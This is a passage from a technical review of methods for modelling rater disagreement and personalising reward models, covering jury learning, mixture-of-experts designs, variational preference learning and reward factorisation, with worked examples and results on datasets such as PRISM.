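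The drop from 0.90 to 0.81 doesn't isolate the value of group information either, because the pooled model also learned from merged labels and lacked the Deep & Cross Network. Some combinations of attributes may also be rare enough to nearly identify individual raters. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) count 2,523 combinations of six attributes among 17,172 raters in the same dataset, an average of fewer than seven raters per combination.

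It's also unclear what the model learned from the IDs. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that shifting a toxicity model's score by a fixed amount for each rater makes it far more accurate for individuals. As with Deng and colleagues' sentiment results, a good part of the improvement could come from learning how each person uses the scale. The ablation can't check this because it doesn't include a model with only these fixed shifts.

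The full model's errors were much more even across groups than the pooled model's. The pooled model's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, a gap of 0.29. The full model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62, a gap of 0.03. The pooled model's higher error for Black raters wasn't simply due to a smaller group, since they outnumbered Asian raters by more than two to one in the test.

The team also tested predictions for whole juries on 550 comments that ten people had rated. They averaged the model's predictions for those ten people and compared this with the average of the real ratings. The error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the pooled model on merged labels. If the errors for the ten raters were independent, averaging would have reduced the individual error of 0.61 to roughly 0.2, so the predictions probably share some errors. The model was also given the identities of the ten raters,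 so the test doesn't measure how well a jury drawn at random from chosen groups would match a real one.

### The moderators' juries

To find out what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all active on Discord. Each moderator saw a sample of comments from a hypothetical platform and filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The analysis covers 16 of the juries. It excludes the other two because their moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", while in the dataset it refers to people who described themselves that way.

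The moderators built juries that were much more diverse than the dataset's raters. On the average comment, 74% of the raters were White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, who are very rare in the data. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, fairness or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. One gave fewer seats to groups that might harm minorities.

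On average, these juries reversed the pooled model's verdict on 13.6% of comments, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between moderators. The comments with reversed verdicts were more divisive, with two randomly chosen raters disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others. The full model was also much better than the pooled model at predicting raters who fitted the moderators' choices, with an error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

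The 14% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury. Gordon and colleagues changed both the model and the jury's composition, and a jury with the dataset's mix of raters would also have disagreed with the pooled model on some comments. Divisive comments tend to score near the threshold, where either change can easily reverse a verdict. A fairer test would use the jury model for both compositions. The moderators also chose their juries before the team computed any verdicts, so the study shows whom they wanted to hear from but not whether they would have accepted the results.

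### Who picks the jury

Gordon and colleagues argue that developers should explicitly choose whose views a classifier follows, because every classifier already favours some people's views and majority voting keeps developers from noticing whose. A model could instead report that 60% of raters would call a comment toxic, but the site would still have to decide whether to remove it. Developers also can't afford to collect a new dataset for every community. With jury learning, they can reuse one dataset and state whose views they are following.

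When a jury's composition is stated, people can object to it. Gordon and colleagues recommend that companies publish their juries and let anyone try out alternatives. They compare the discussions this might start to a Batson challenge, in which a party in an American court argues that the other side removed a juror on forbidden grounds, such as race.

In jury learning, a single developer can choose every juror, whereas in an American court opposing sides contest the selection. Gordon and colleagues admit that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company could use its jury to deflect blame for unpopular decisions. They present the method as a fairer procedure but don't promise fair outcomes. That defence seems incomplete as long as the company controls the procedure. They suggest involving the people affected, and in their imagined example the founder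 of a news-sharing site agrees on a jury with members of her community, but the system doesn't require this.

The jurors also don't take part in the decision. They rated some comments for a study, and a model predicts what they would think of a new one. They can't ask who wrote it or talk to each other. This matters most for private context. A member of a real jury who recognised a reclaimed slur could explain it and perhaps persuade the other eleven, but in a simulated jury that person's low toxicity rating is just one of twelve that are averaged.

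In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked social media users about decisions made by contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of real users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, but agreeing with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than how it was made. Publishing a jury's composition may therefore do little to satisfy someone who thinks the verdict is wrong.

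### Later designs that give demographics more structure

Xu and colleagues released DEM-MoE in August 2025 and presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026. It takes the same inputs as jury learning (text, rater embedding and demographic embeddings) but combines them differently. Jury learning sends every rater through the same layers. DEM-MoE is a mixture of experts, a network containing several smaller networks and a gate that chooses among them. With $x$ for the combined inputs, the gate gives each expert $j$ a weight $p_j$ and keeps only the two or three experts with the largest weights:

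$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx + b), \qquad h = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j f_j(x)$$

Here softmax turns the gate's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, $f_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$, and a final layer turns $h$ into a rating. Because $x$ includes the rater and their groups, the gate can send the same comment through different experts for different raters. Xu and colleagues expected this to help when people from similar backgrounds judge texts in similar ways.

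DEM-MoE was tested on five datasets. On the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used, it had the lowest error in every demographic group. It also did well on offensive comments and on conversations between doctors and patients. On chatbot conversations rated for safety, where demographics predicted the ratings only weakly, it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model. Jury learning was often among the second-best systems but did much worse on the toxicity data.

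That last result doesn't necessarily count against jury learning's design. Only 40% of raters in the toxicity data appeared in both the training and test sets, whereas Gordon and colleagues wanted to predict people whose other labels the model had seen. DEM-MoE gives every new rater the same default embedding, so attributes are the only personal information it has about them. The rerun version of jury learning also had fewer trainable parameters than DEM-MoE (0.49 million against 2.47 million). Size could be one reason for DEM-MoE's lead, although Xu and colleagues point out that it often beat much larger models.

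DEM-MoE was compared with two baselines that use rater identity without demographics. One uses the pair of embeddings from Deng and colleagues. The other, probabilistic matrix factorisation, uses only rater and item IDs, not the text. Since the test items were new, it could hardly learn more than how each rater tends to score, yet it beat a Llama model on the doctor-patient data. Both baselines are built very differently from DEM-MoE, so its lead over them can't show how much the demographic inputs contributed. A clean test would remove those inputs and leave the rest of DEM-MoE unchanged.

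*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) leaves a similar gap. On part of the same toxicity data, its demographic model had an F1 of 0.645, against 0.543 for a model with a separate head for each rater. But most raters had about 20 training labels or fewer, too few to train a head, so this was a weak test of conditioning on rater identity.

Xu and colleagues also found that different groups' ratings passed through different experts. However, their training loss includes a term for how much groups differ in the experts they use, the same quantity they then measured. Some specialisation was therefore likely whether or not the groups judge texts differently.

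In the same paper, Xu and colleagues also asked four language models to rate items as a person with given demographics might, without showing them any of that person's labels. On politeness and doctor-patient communication, all four made larger errors than guessing the dataset's average rating would have produced. On each of the other three datasets, at least one model beat that guess. Adding the generated ratings to DEM-MoE's training data helped with offensiveness and safety but not with the doctor-patient conversations, where ratings may depend heavily on people's own experience of medical care. They advise against using generated ratings in place of real people's judgments.

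*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) describes DiADEM, a system released in April that gives each demographic attribute its own representation and learns how much weight to put on it. DiADEM combines the rater's information with the item's, partly by multiplying them entry by entry as a cross layer does. An extra term in the training loss penalises the model for misjudging how much the ratings of an item vary. Without such a term, a model can keep its errors low by predicting middling ratings for everyone, which makes people seem to agree more than they do.

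DiADEM outperformed prompted language models and other neural networks on two datasets, DICES (the safety of chatbot conversations) and VOICED (offence in political comments). On DICES, its predicted disagreement had a correlation of 0.75 with the raters' actual disagreement. This strong result isn't evidence that the model needed information about the raters, because in Davani and colleagues' experiments, a model given only the text predicted disagreement about as well as one with a separate head for each rater.

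Race and age received the largest weights on both datasets. Shetty and colleagues take this to mean that race and age drive disagreement more than other attributes do, but the weights measure only relative importance, and the top-ranked attribute can still explain little. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, race was also the strongest predictor on the safety data, which comes from DICES too, and age was second. But demographics as a whole predicted ratings less well on that data than on any of their other datasets. An attribute may also explain nothing more once the model has rater IDs.

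## Variational preference learning: inferring a rater's context from past choices

In jury learning, a developer openly chooses whose ratings count. A reward model trained on everyone's pairwise choices lacks this setting but still combines conflicting preferences into a single score. That score ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average chance of being preferred over the others.

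### How pooled training ranks responses

At the best fit, the wins that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for each response add up to the response's actual wins:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)} + e^{\hat u(c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } c)$$

The left side grows with $\hat u(a)$, the fitted score of response $a$, so a response that wins more often overall gets a higher score. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often.

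The Pell Grant response lost because most customers were mildly against it, but the response with the highest average utility can lose even when most raters favour it. Here is an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, worked out for ten raters and three responses.

| Response | Utility for 6 raters | Utility for 3 raters | Utility for 1 rater | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
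| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Response A has the highest average utility, and six of the ten raters prefer it to either alternative. But B has the highest Borda count, because nine raters prefer B to C and only six prefer A to C. (Each count includes a tie with the response itself, so A's is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3.) With A's score fixed at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.15 for B and −1.03 for C. The model therefore predicts that 54% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

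Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If two of A's six supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would drop to 0.53 and A would win.

Pooled training ranks responses by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That might hold for random mistakes, but it doesn't hold in the table, where raters get different utilities from A but the same utility from C.

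No method trained only on pooled comparisons can always recover the average value of a response across raters. Suppose half the raters value response B 3 units more than A, and the other half value it 1 unit less, so B is better on average. If the figures were instead 1 unit more and 3 units less, A would be better. Raters split evenly in both cases, so the comparisons look identical. Rater IDs wouldn't help here, because each person makes the same choice in both cases. A model can use IDs to learn who prefers which response, but not how strongly, unless people with stronger preferences also choose more consistently.

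Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest at least detecting hidden context. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. They tried it on comparisons that judged chatbot responses by either helpfulness or harmlessness, without labeling which criterion applied. The responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the researchers trained on one criterion at a time. Judging each response by the low end of its range also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One version scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. However, the range doesn't show how a particular rater will judge a response.

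### An encoder for past choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), a method for predicting which option each rater will prefer. VPL uses a few of a rater's earlier comparisons to infer a vector $z$ that represents their hidden context. This personalises the reward model, because its score $u(a, z)$ depends on whose preferences it is predicting.

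The first part of VPL is an encoder that takes a small set $C$ of comparisons along with the rater's choices. A language model turns each response and its prompt into a vector, a small network combines the two vectors in each comparison, and an attention layer merges the comparisons. The encoder outputs a normal distribution over $z$, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. The second part of VPL scores a new response using its text and a $z$ drawn from this distribution. Unlike Deng and colleagues' history embedding, VPL's encoder also uses the texts, so it can detect what a rater's chosen responses have in common.

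Both parts learn together by maximising, on average over raters and comparisons,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log p(y \mid a, b, z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term measures fit. It is the log-probability that the model gives to the rater's actual choice $y$ between responses $a$ and $b$, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores $u(a,z)$ and $u(b,z)$. The second term is a charge for how far the rater's distribution $q(z \mid C)$ lies from the prior $p(z)$, which is the same for everyone and usually a standard normal distribution. For one coordinate with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the distance is

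$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

This penalty is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Moving a rater away from the centre, or locating them more precisely, is worthwhile only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the added penalty.

The penalty discourages $z$ from carrying information about a rater's comparisons, because the distance, averaged over raters, is at least as large as the mutual information between $z$ and the comparisons in $C$. Suppose two equally common types of rater always disagree about a pair. Knowing a rater's type improves the first term by ln 2, about 0.69, on that pair, but telling the types apart adds a penalty of at least 0.69β. At β = 1 the model gains nothing by telling them apart, which helps explain why Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 or even 0 in their language experiments.

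VPL's training data must identify which comparisons came from the same person, but it doesn't need to include demographic attributes. The encoder can produce a $z$ for a new rater once they have answered a few questions, so VPL doesn't need a new embedding or output head for that person.

Comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that the scale varied widely between values of $z$. For tasks with simulated robots, they replaced each option's score with its average probability of beating a sample of alternatives. This is Borda count again, but within one person's preferences, so a majority's preferences can't override anyone else's.

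### Results with simulated raters

Poddar and colleagues simulated all the raters in their experiments. In one robot task, 100 raters each ranked five places to put a bowl, and VPL was much better than the pooled methods at finding the right place. In other robot tasks, choosing the questions that would reveal most about $z$ halved the number needed for the same performance.

The team built two language datasets. In Pets, both raters like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats. UltraFeedback-P uses chatbot responses that GPT-4 had scored for several qualities. Each simulated rater always picks the response with the higher score for one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the percentage of choices that models based on GPT-2 predicted correctly.

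| Dataset | Simulated raters | Comparisons the encoder saw | Pooled model | Distributional model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 2 | 1 to 4 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Pets, dog against cat only | 2 | 1 to 4 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two qualities | 2 | 8 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four qualities | 4 | 2 to 8 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

These datasets made it easy to identify the rater. On Pets, the encoder received only comparisons between dogs and cats, so one comparison was enough. In the two-quality data, Poddar and colleagues kept only pairs on which the two raters disagreed, so one comparison is again enough in principle. A pooled model can't beat chance on such pairs, so its score of 50% doesn't show how well pooled models do on ordinary data.

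VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the answers given to the encoder were reversed. When half were reversed, the answers carried no information about the rater, and VPL did no better than the pooled model.

β was 0 on both UltraFeedback-P datasets, which removes the second term. Nothing then discourages the encoder from producing a very narrow distribution for every rater, so the distribution's width may not reflect real uncertainty. Poddar and colleagues call the lack of large, realistic datasets a key limitation.

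### Posterior collapse

Later tests with newer language models were much less encouraging. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL with two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. On the four-quality data, the encoder's output was practically the same for every rater at all three values of β they tried. VPL predicted 57.0% of choices correctly with the smaller model and 57.1% with the larger one, no better than pooled models (57.1% and 57.4%). Researchers call the encoder's failure posterior collapse because the posterior, the distribution over $z$ given the rater's comparisons, falls back to the prior.

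A high β can't be the whole explanation, because on the two-quality data $z$ collapsed at the lowest β but not at the middle one. Kim and Kim suggest two other causes. Long, varied texts and noisy choices are hard to compress, so $z$ is unreliable early in training and the scoring network learns to score responses without it. A strong language model can also predict many choices from the responses alone. The second explanation fits the results on Pets, where VPL scored 99.7% with the smaller Llama model and only 75.3% with the larger one.

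A $z$ that differs between raters may still be of little use. With the larger model and the middle value of β, 91% of its coordinates varied noticeably on the two-quality data, yet VPL scored 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for the pooled model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that VPL did no better with 20 of a user's responses than with 10, which is a milder sign of trouble.

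Kim and Kim's results don't directly contradict the earlier gains, because Kim and Kim used different language models and didn't report results for β = 0. They also seem to have kept some pairs on which the raters agree, since their pooled model scored about 62% on the two-quality data.

Their fix, swap-guided preference learning, starts with a test for collapse. They reverse all of a rater's choices to create an imaginary rater with opposite tastes. A working encoder should then flip the sign of the mean and leave the variance unchanged, whereas a collapsed encoder gives the same output as before. The fix adds a penalty that encourages this mirroring. It also adds a normalising flow, a series of learned transformations that can bend a normal distribution into more complex shapes, and lets $z$ rescale the numbers that represent each response.

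This repair raised accuracy on the four-quality data to 61.6% with the smaller model and 62.2% with the larger one. The flow seems essential, since the other two parts scored 56.9% without it and $z$ remained collapsed. The repair beat pooling by only about one point on the two-quality data, and its lead on the four-quality data shrank to about the same size when the encoder had just two to four comparisons per rater. All these tests still used simulated raters.

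### Variational reward factorisation

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also infer a distribution for each rater but use it differently. Their model learns $K$ scoring functions shared by everyone, usually 8 or 12, and gives each rater a personal mix of them:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y), \qquad w_{u,k} \propto e^{-d_{u,k}/\tau}$$

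Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the score that function $k$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_{u,k}$ is rater $u$'s weight on that function. Each function has its own normal distribution in the same space as the raters. The distance $d_{u,k}$ between the rater's distribution and the function's reflects differences in both location and spread, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the nearest functions. The encoder produces a distribution for each comparison and multiplies these to get the rater's distribution, so comparisons with narrower distributions count for more and the rater's distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate.

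The model also uses a different prior, an equal mixture of the $K$ functions' distributions, so the penalty draws raters towards patterns found across the population instead of a single centre. In training, the model makes less confident predictions when the functions in a rater's mix disagree about a pair.

Lee and colleagues tested this on three datasets. PersonalLLM has 2,000 simulated raters. In TL;DR, 40 people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in PRISM, 1,246 people scored chatbot responses. Half the raters in each dataset were absent from training, and the table shows the percentage of their choices that each model predicted correctly. The results are for the most varied version of PersonalLLM and the version of TL;DR with more training data.

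| Dataset | Comparisons per new rater | Pooled model | VPL | Variational reward factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 9 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 95.1 |
| TL;DR (human) | 50 | 60.4 | 56.7 | 62.4 |
| PRISM (human) | about 10 | 60.2 | 58.8 | 61.6 |

The gain over pooling is 4.6 points for simulated raters but only 2.0 and 1.4 points for people. The gains are similar for raters seen in training. The simulated data suits the method unusually well because each PersonalLLM rater is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, which is the kind of structure the method assumes. The PRISM test pairs the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses in each interaction, so it leaves out most comparisons between responses with similar scores.

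The shared functions don't produce the gain by themselves. Removing either the reduced confidence on disputed pairs or the term that keeps the functions apart lowered overall accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. The method's probabilities were more trustworthy than the pooled model's on PRISM, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model.

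VPL did worse than pooling on all three datasets. Collapse alone would have made it perform about as well as pooling, so it probably had other problems here.

### What the vector contains

With simulated raters, researchers can compare $z$ with the rule that generated the choices. On the two-quality data, Poddar and colleagues found that $z$ formed separate clusters for the rater who wanted helpfulness and the one who wanted honesty. Human raters have no known rule to compare against, so to interpret their shared functions, Lee and colleagues gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten comparisons from raters close to each function and asked what drove the raters' choices. The labels, such as "Conversational & Natural" and "Empathetic & Principled", plausibly describe the chosen responses, but the raters may have chosen them for other reasons.

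Learned components often don't have a clear meaning. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined reward models that combine several scoring components, with weights that depend on the prompt. They trained models with five components on preferences from Reddit and looked at the 50 prompts that gave each component the most weight. With ordinary training, 61% of these prompts came from the component's main subject area, such as cooking or fiction. Extra training terms that kept the components distinct raised this to 85% but lowered accuracy by nearly three points. Even the clearer components show which prompts a scoring rule applies to, but they don't show why anyone prefers a response.

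The model's design also limits what $z$ can represent. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) uses a version of VPL in which $z$ adds an amount to option A or option B regardless of what either response contains. As written, that formula can capture a habit of picking the first option but not a preference for short answers.

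VPL can represent such tastes, but its objective rewards only accurate predictions and closeness to the prior. Neither term makes a coordinate of $z$ correspond to a value, an experience or a piece of knowledge, so $z$ only summarises the rater's past choices, including any consistent mistakes.

Suppose two customers of the college-admissions chatbot always reject answers that mention the Pell Grant. One is well off and finds the information irrelevant. The other needs the grant but dislikes long answers, and the answers that mention it happen to be longer. If both saw the same pairs, the model infers the same $z$ for both and predicts that each would reject a short answer about the grant. The difference would show if each compared a short answer that mentions the grant with a long one that doesn't. Poddar and colleagues' method of choosing informative questions could find such a pair, but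 only if the model had already learned from other raters to treat length and subject separately.

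## Reward factorisation with few comparisons per rater

Variational preference learning depends on an encoder to summarise a rater's past choices, and with newer language models that encoder often failed. In March and April 2025, three teams published a simpler design. They dropped the encoder and gave each rater $u$ a short list of weights on features that all raters share:

$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

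Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describe response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_u$ records how much rater $u$ likes or dislikes each feature. A later variant by Lee and colleagues reintroduces an encoder to compute the weights.

For the two customers who always rejected answers about the Pell Grant, suppose one feature is 1 when an answer mentions the grant and another is 1 when the answer is long. The well-off customer has weights (−2, 0), and the customer who dislikes long answers has (0, −2). The weights distinguish the two customers, even though both score a long answer about the grant two points below a short answer that doesn't mention it.

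*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) traces reward factorisation to methods that complete a table with one row per rater and one column per item. Each rater fills in very few cells, but if a few patterns explain most of the table, other raters' entries help to predict that rater's missing entries. Chatbots can produce far too many responses for a model to learn each column separately, so a neural network computes each response's features from its text.

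### Training the features and adding a rater

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) start from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, and replace its final layer with $d$ outputs, one per feature. The training data are pairwise choices with rater IDs, so raters never have to explain what they like. Training adjusts the features and each rater's weights on them together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

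For a new rater, the features stay fixed and only $w_u$ has to be fitted to that person's choices. This is logistic regression on the differences between the responses' features, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

Many sets of features fit the raters' choices equally well. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $\phi$ with $M\phi$ and every $w_u$ with $(M^{-1})^\top w_u$ leaves all the scores unchanged. The choices alone therefore don't support Barreto and colleagues' suggestion that each feature can be read as a criterion people use. Whether the features are distinct can still matter for adaptation. Wang and colleagues trained mixtures of scoring components, then adjusted the mix with 50 examples of a new preference. This raised accuracy by 25.8 points when training had kept the components distinct, and by 9.6 points when it hadn't.

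Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated raters. They measured 13 properties of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and made each rater like or dislike every property, which allows 8,192 different raters. The model did not see these properties and had to learn its own features. With 32 features and ten comparisons per rater, it predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 raters who were not in the training data. Accuracy was good with 30 comparisons and rose only slightly after that.

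Fitting personal weights to the features of a pooled reward model did no better than the pooled model, so the useful features came from training that distinguished between raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading language models of 2024, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in the prompt. On UltraFeedback data with raters seen in training, the factorised model scored 61.6%, compared with the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues had reported for variational preference learning.

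Another test used existing reward models as raters and kept only the examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. The factorised model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. Each rater model had learned from many people's pooled choices, so their judgments probably varied less than those of individual people would.

### More raters or more labels from each

With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between many raters who label little and a few who label a lot. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a given model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. For $m$ raters with $n$ comparisons each, and leaving out terms that matter little when $m$ is large, the gap is with probability $1-\delta$ at most about

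$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one rater's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Extra labels from the same people reduce only the part due to $V_{\text{within}}$. Apart from the constant, the quantity under the root is $V_{\text{within}}/1000 + V_{\text{between}}/100$ with ten comparisons from each of 100 raters, and $V_{\text{within}}/1000 + V_{\text{between}}/1000$ with one comparison from each of 1,000 raters.

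The bound is therefore smallest with one comparison per rater. That design works well for measuring how a model performs across a population, but one comparison reveals almost nothing about a person's weights, so personalisation requires some raters who answer many questions.

### What twenty comparisons can reveal

Fisher information measures how tightly data constrain an unknown number. Let $\delta$ now be the difference between two responses' features and $p$ the probability that the rater picks the first response. One comparison contributes

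$$p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 1/4, when the rater is equally likely to pick either response. If $\delta$ has length 1, a comparison supplies at most a quarter of a unit of information, which the $d$ weights have to share. When $n$ comparisons are spread evenly, each weight gets at most $n/4d$ units. The standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least one over the square root of the information, so

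$$\text{SE} \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}$$

With 20 comparisons, the standard error is at least 0.45 when estimating one weight and at least 1.26 per weight when estimating eight. If a rater is indifferent to a feature, an error of 0.45 makes the model predict a 61% chance that they choose the response with one more unit of it, and an error of 1.26 raises that to 78%. Reducing the error to 0.45 for all eight weights takes at least 160 comparisons.

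This formula assumes a large sample, and results can be worse with a small one. As with a separate head, when there are no more answers than weights, some set of weights usually predicts every answer correctly. Doubling those weights improves the fit further, so without regularisation the estimates grow without bound.

A model can predict a rater's choice without precise weights, because it only has to get the sign of $w_u \cdot \delta$ right. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters also never contradicted themselves, so every answer was reliable evidence. Human raters are less consistent, as the repeated-labelling result cited by Xu and Jurgens showed, so a model needs more of their answers to learn the same thing.

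### Borrowing from other raters

A prior, an assumption about how weights vary across the population, reduces the error by using other raters' answers. Suppose a weight is normally distributed among raters with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The best estimate is then approximately a blend of the rater's own estimate $\hat w$ and the average:

$$s\,\hat w + (1-s)\,\mu, \qquad s = \frac{n/4d}{n/4d + 1/\tau^2}$$

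With 20 comparisons, eight weights and $\tau = 1$, $s$ is 0.38, so the population average counts for more than the rater's own answers. The table shows the root-mean-square error in one weight, calculated as if every comparison supplied the full quarter unit.

| Rater's true distance from the average | Error without a prior | Error with a prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.49 |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.26 | 0.78 |
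| 2 standard deviations | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.26 | 1.91 |

For any one weight, the prior helps raters within about 1.9 standard deviations of the average. The 6% or so further out are worse off, because the blend pulls their estimates too strongly towards everyone else's. A rater whose true weight is 2 gets an estimate of 0.77 on average, which would rise to 1.67 with 160 comparisons. This is a problem if the aim is to recover private context, because shrinkage makes unusual raters look ordinary, including the person who recognises a reclaimed slur when few others do.

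It is still hard to model individual raters without sharing some information between them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduced a factorised system called PReF and found that a separate reward model for each user performed poorly. Lee and colleagues found that PReF itself had trouble with new raters. On the most varied version of the simulated PersonalLLM data, it correctly predicted 94.4% of choices for raters seen in training but only 81.1% for new ones, well below the pooled model's 90.5%. They attribute this to estimating each new rater's weights in isolation.

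A prior with several centres can reduce the pull towards a single average. When Lee and colleagues replaced their mixture prior with one standard normal distribution, accuracy on the real raters in PRISM fell from 61.8% to 60.2%, level with the pooled model. Their method's lead over the next-best method for new PRISM raters was largest, at 1.9 points, when each rater had supplied only one comparison.

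LoRe (Bose and colleagues) instead requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so every rater is a mix of the shared scoring functions. This keeps the weights from growing without limit, but it also means that a rater whose tastes don't match any mix gets the nearest available one.

### Preferences that binary comparisons hide

More data can't always separate the preferences of different groups of raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes an analysis by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, who found that when binary choices from such groups are pooled, they may not be enough to identify each group's preferences without further structure. They recommend asking for ternary preferences, which cover three responses at once.

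An indifferent population and a divided one can produce the same pairwise choice rates. In one population, people have no preference among responses A, B and C and choose at random. In another, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Both populations split evenly on every pair. If people instead pick the best of all three, the indifferent population picks each response a third of the time, while the divided one never picks B. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, pairwise choices can't show how the utilities of different responses vary together. The paper therefore uses best-of-three choices.

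Linking answers from the same person also distinguishes the two populations. Everyone in the divided population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while only half of those in the indifferent population who choose A over B also choose B over C. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that earlier work by Lu and Boutilier and by Mao and Wu used groups of comparisons from one user in this way.

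Linking comparisons by rater can even distinguish populations that three-way choices cannot. Suppose half the people in one population rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C, D and half A, B, D, C. Any three of the responses produce the same rankings in both populations, so three-way questions can't distinguish them, but asking each person to compare A with B and then C with D can. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) points out the same limit on three-way comparisons, and cites a proof that with more items even larger comparisons can fail.

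Factorised models already have these links, since their training data include rater IDs. But a link doesn't show whether a person cared about the choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how much observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and how much comes from forcing raters to choose when they would have given another answer, such as a tie. A "no preference" button would help. The problem also affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this method follows Borda count as well.

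### PRISM and the limits of four comparisons

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is the main dataset for testing these methods on real people. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. They also answered a detailed survey about themselves and their preferences. Experiments usually reduce the scores to pairwise choices, which discards how strongly each person preferred one response to another.

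Bose and colleagues kept the 1,286 participants with at least six conversations and put half of them in the training set. LoRe computed its features with a single linear layer on top of an existing reward model. Raters absent from training supplied 3.9 comparisons each on average. LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of their choices, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model. Its accuracy on raters seen in training was also 71.0%.

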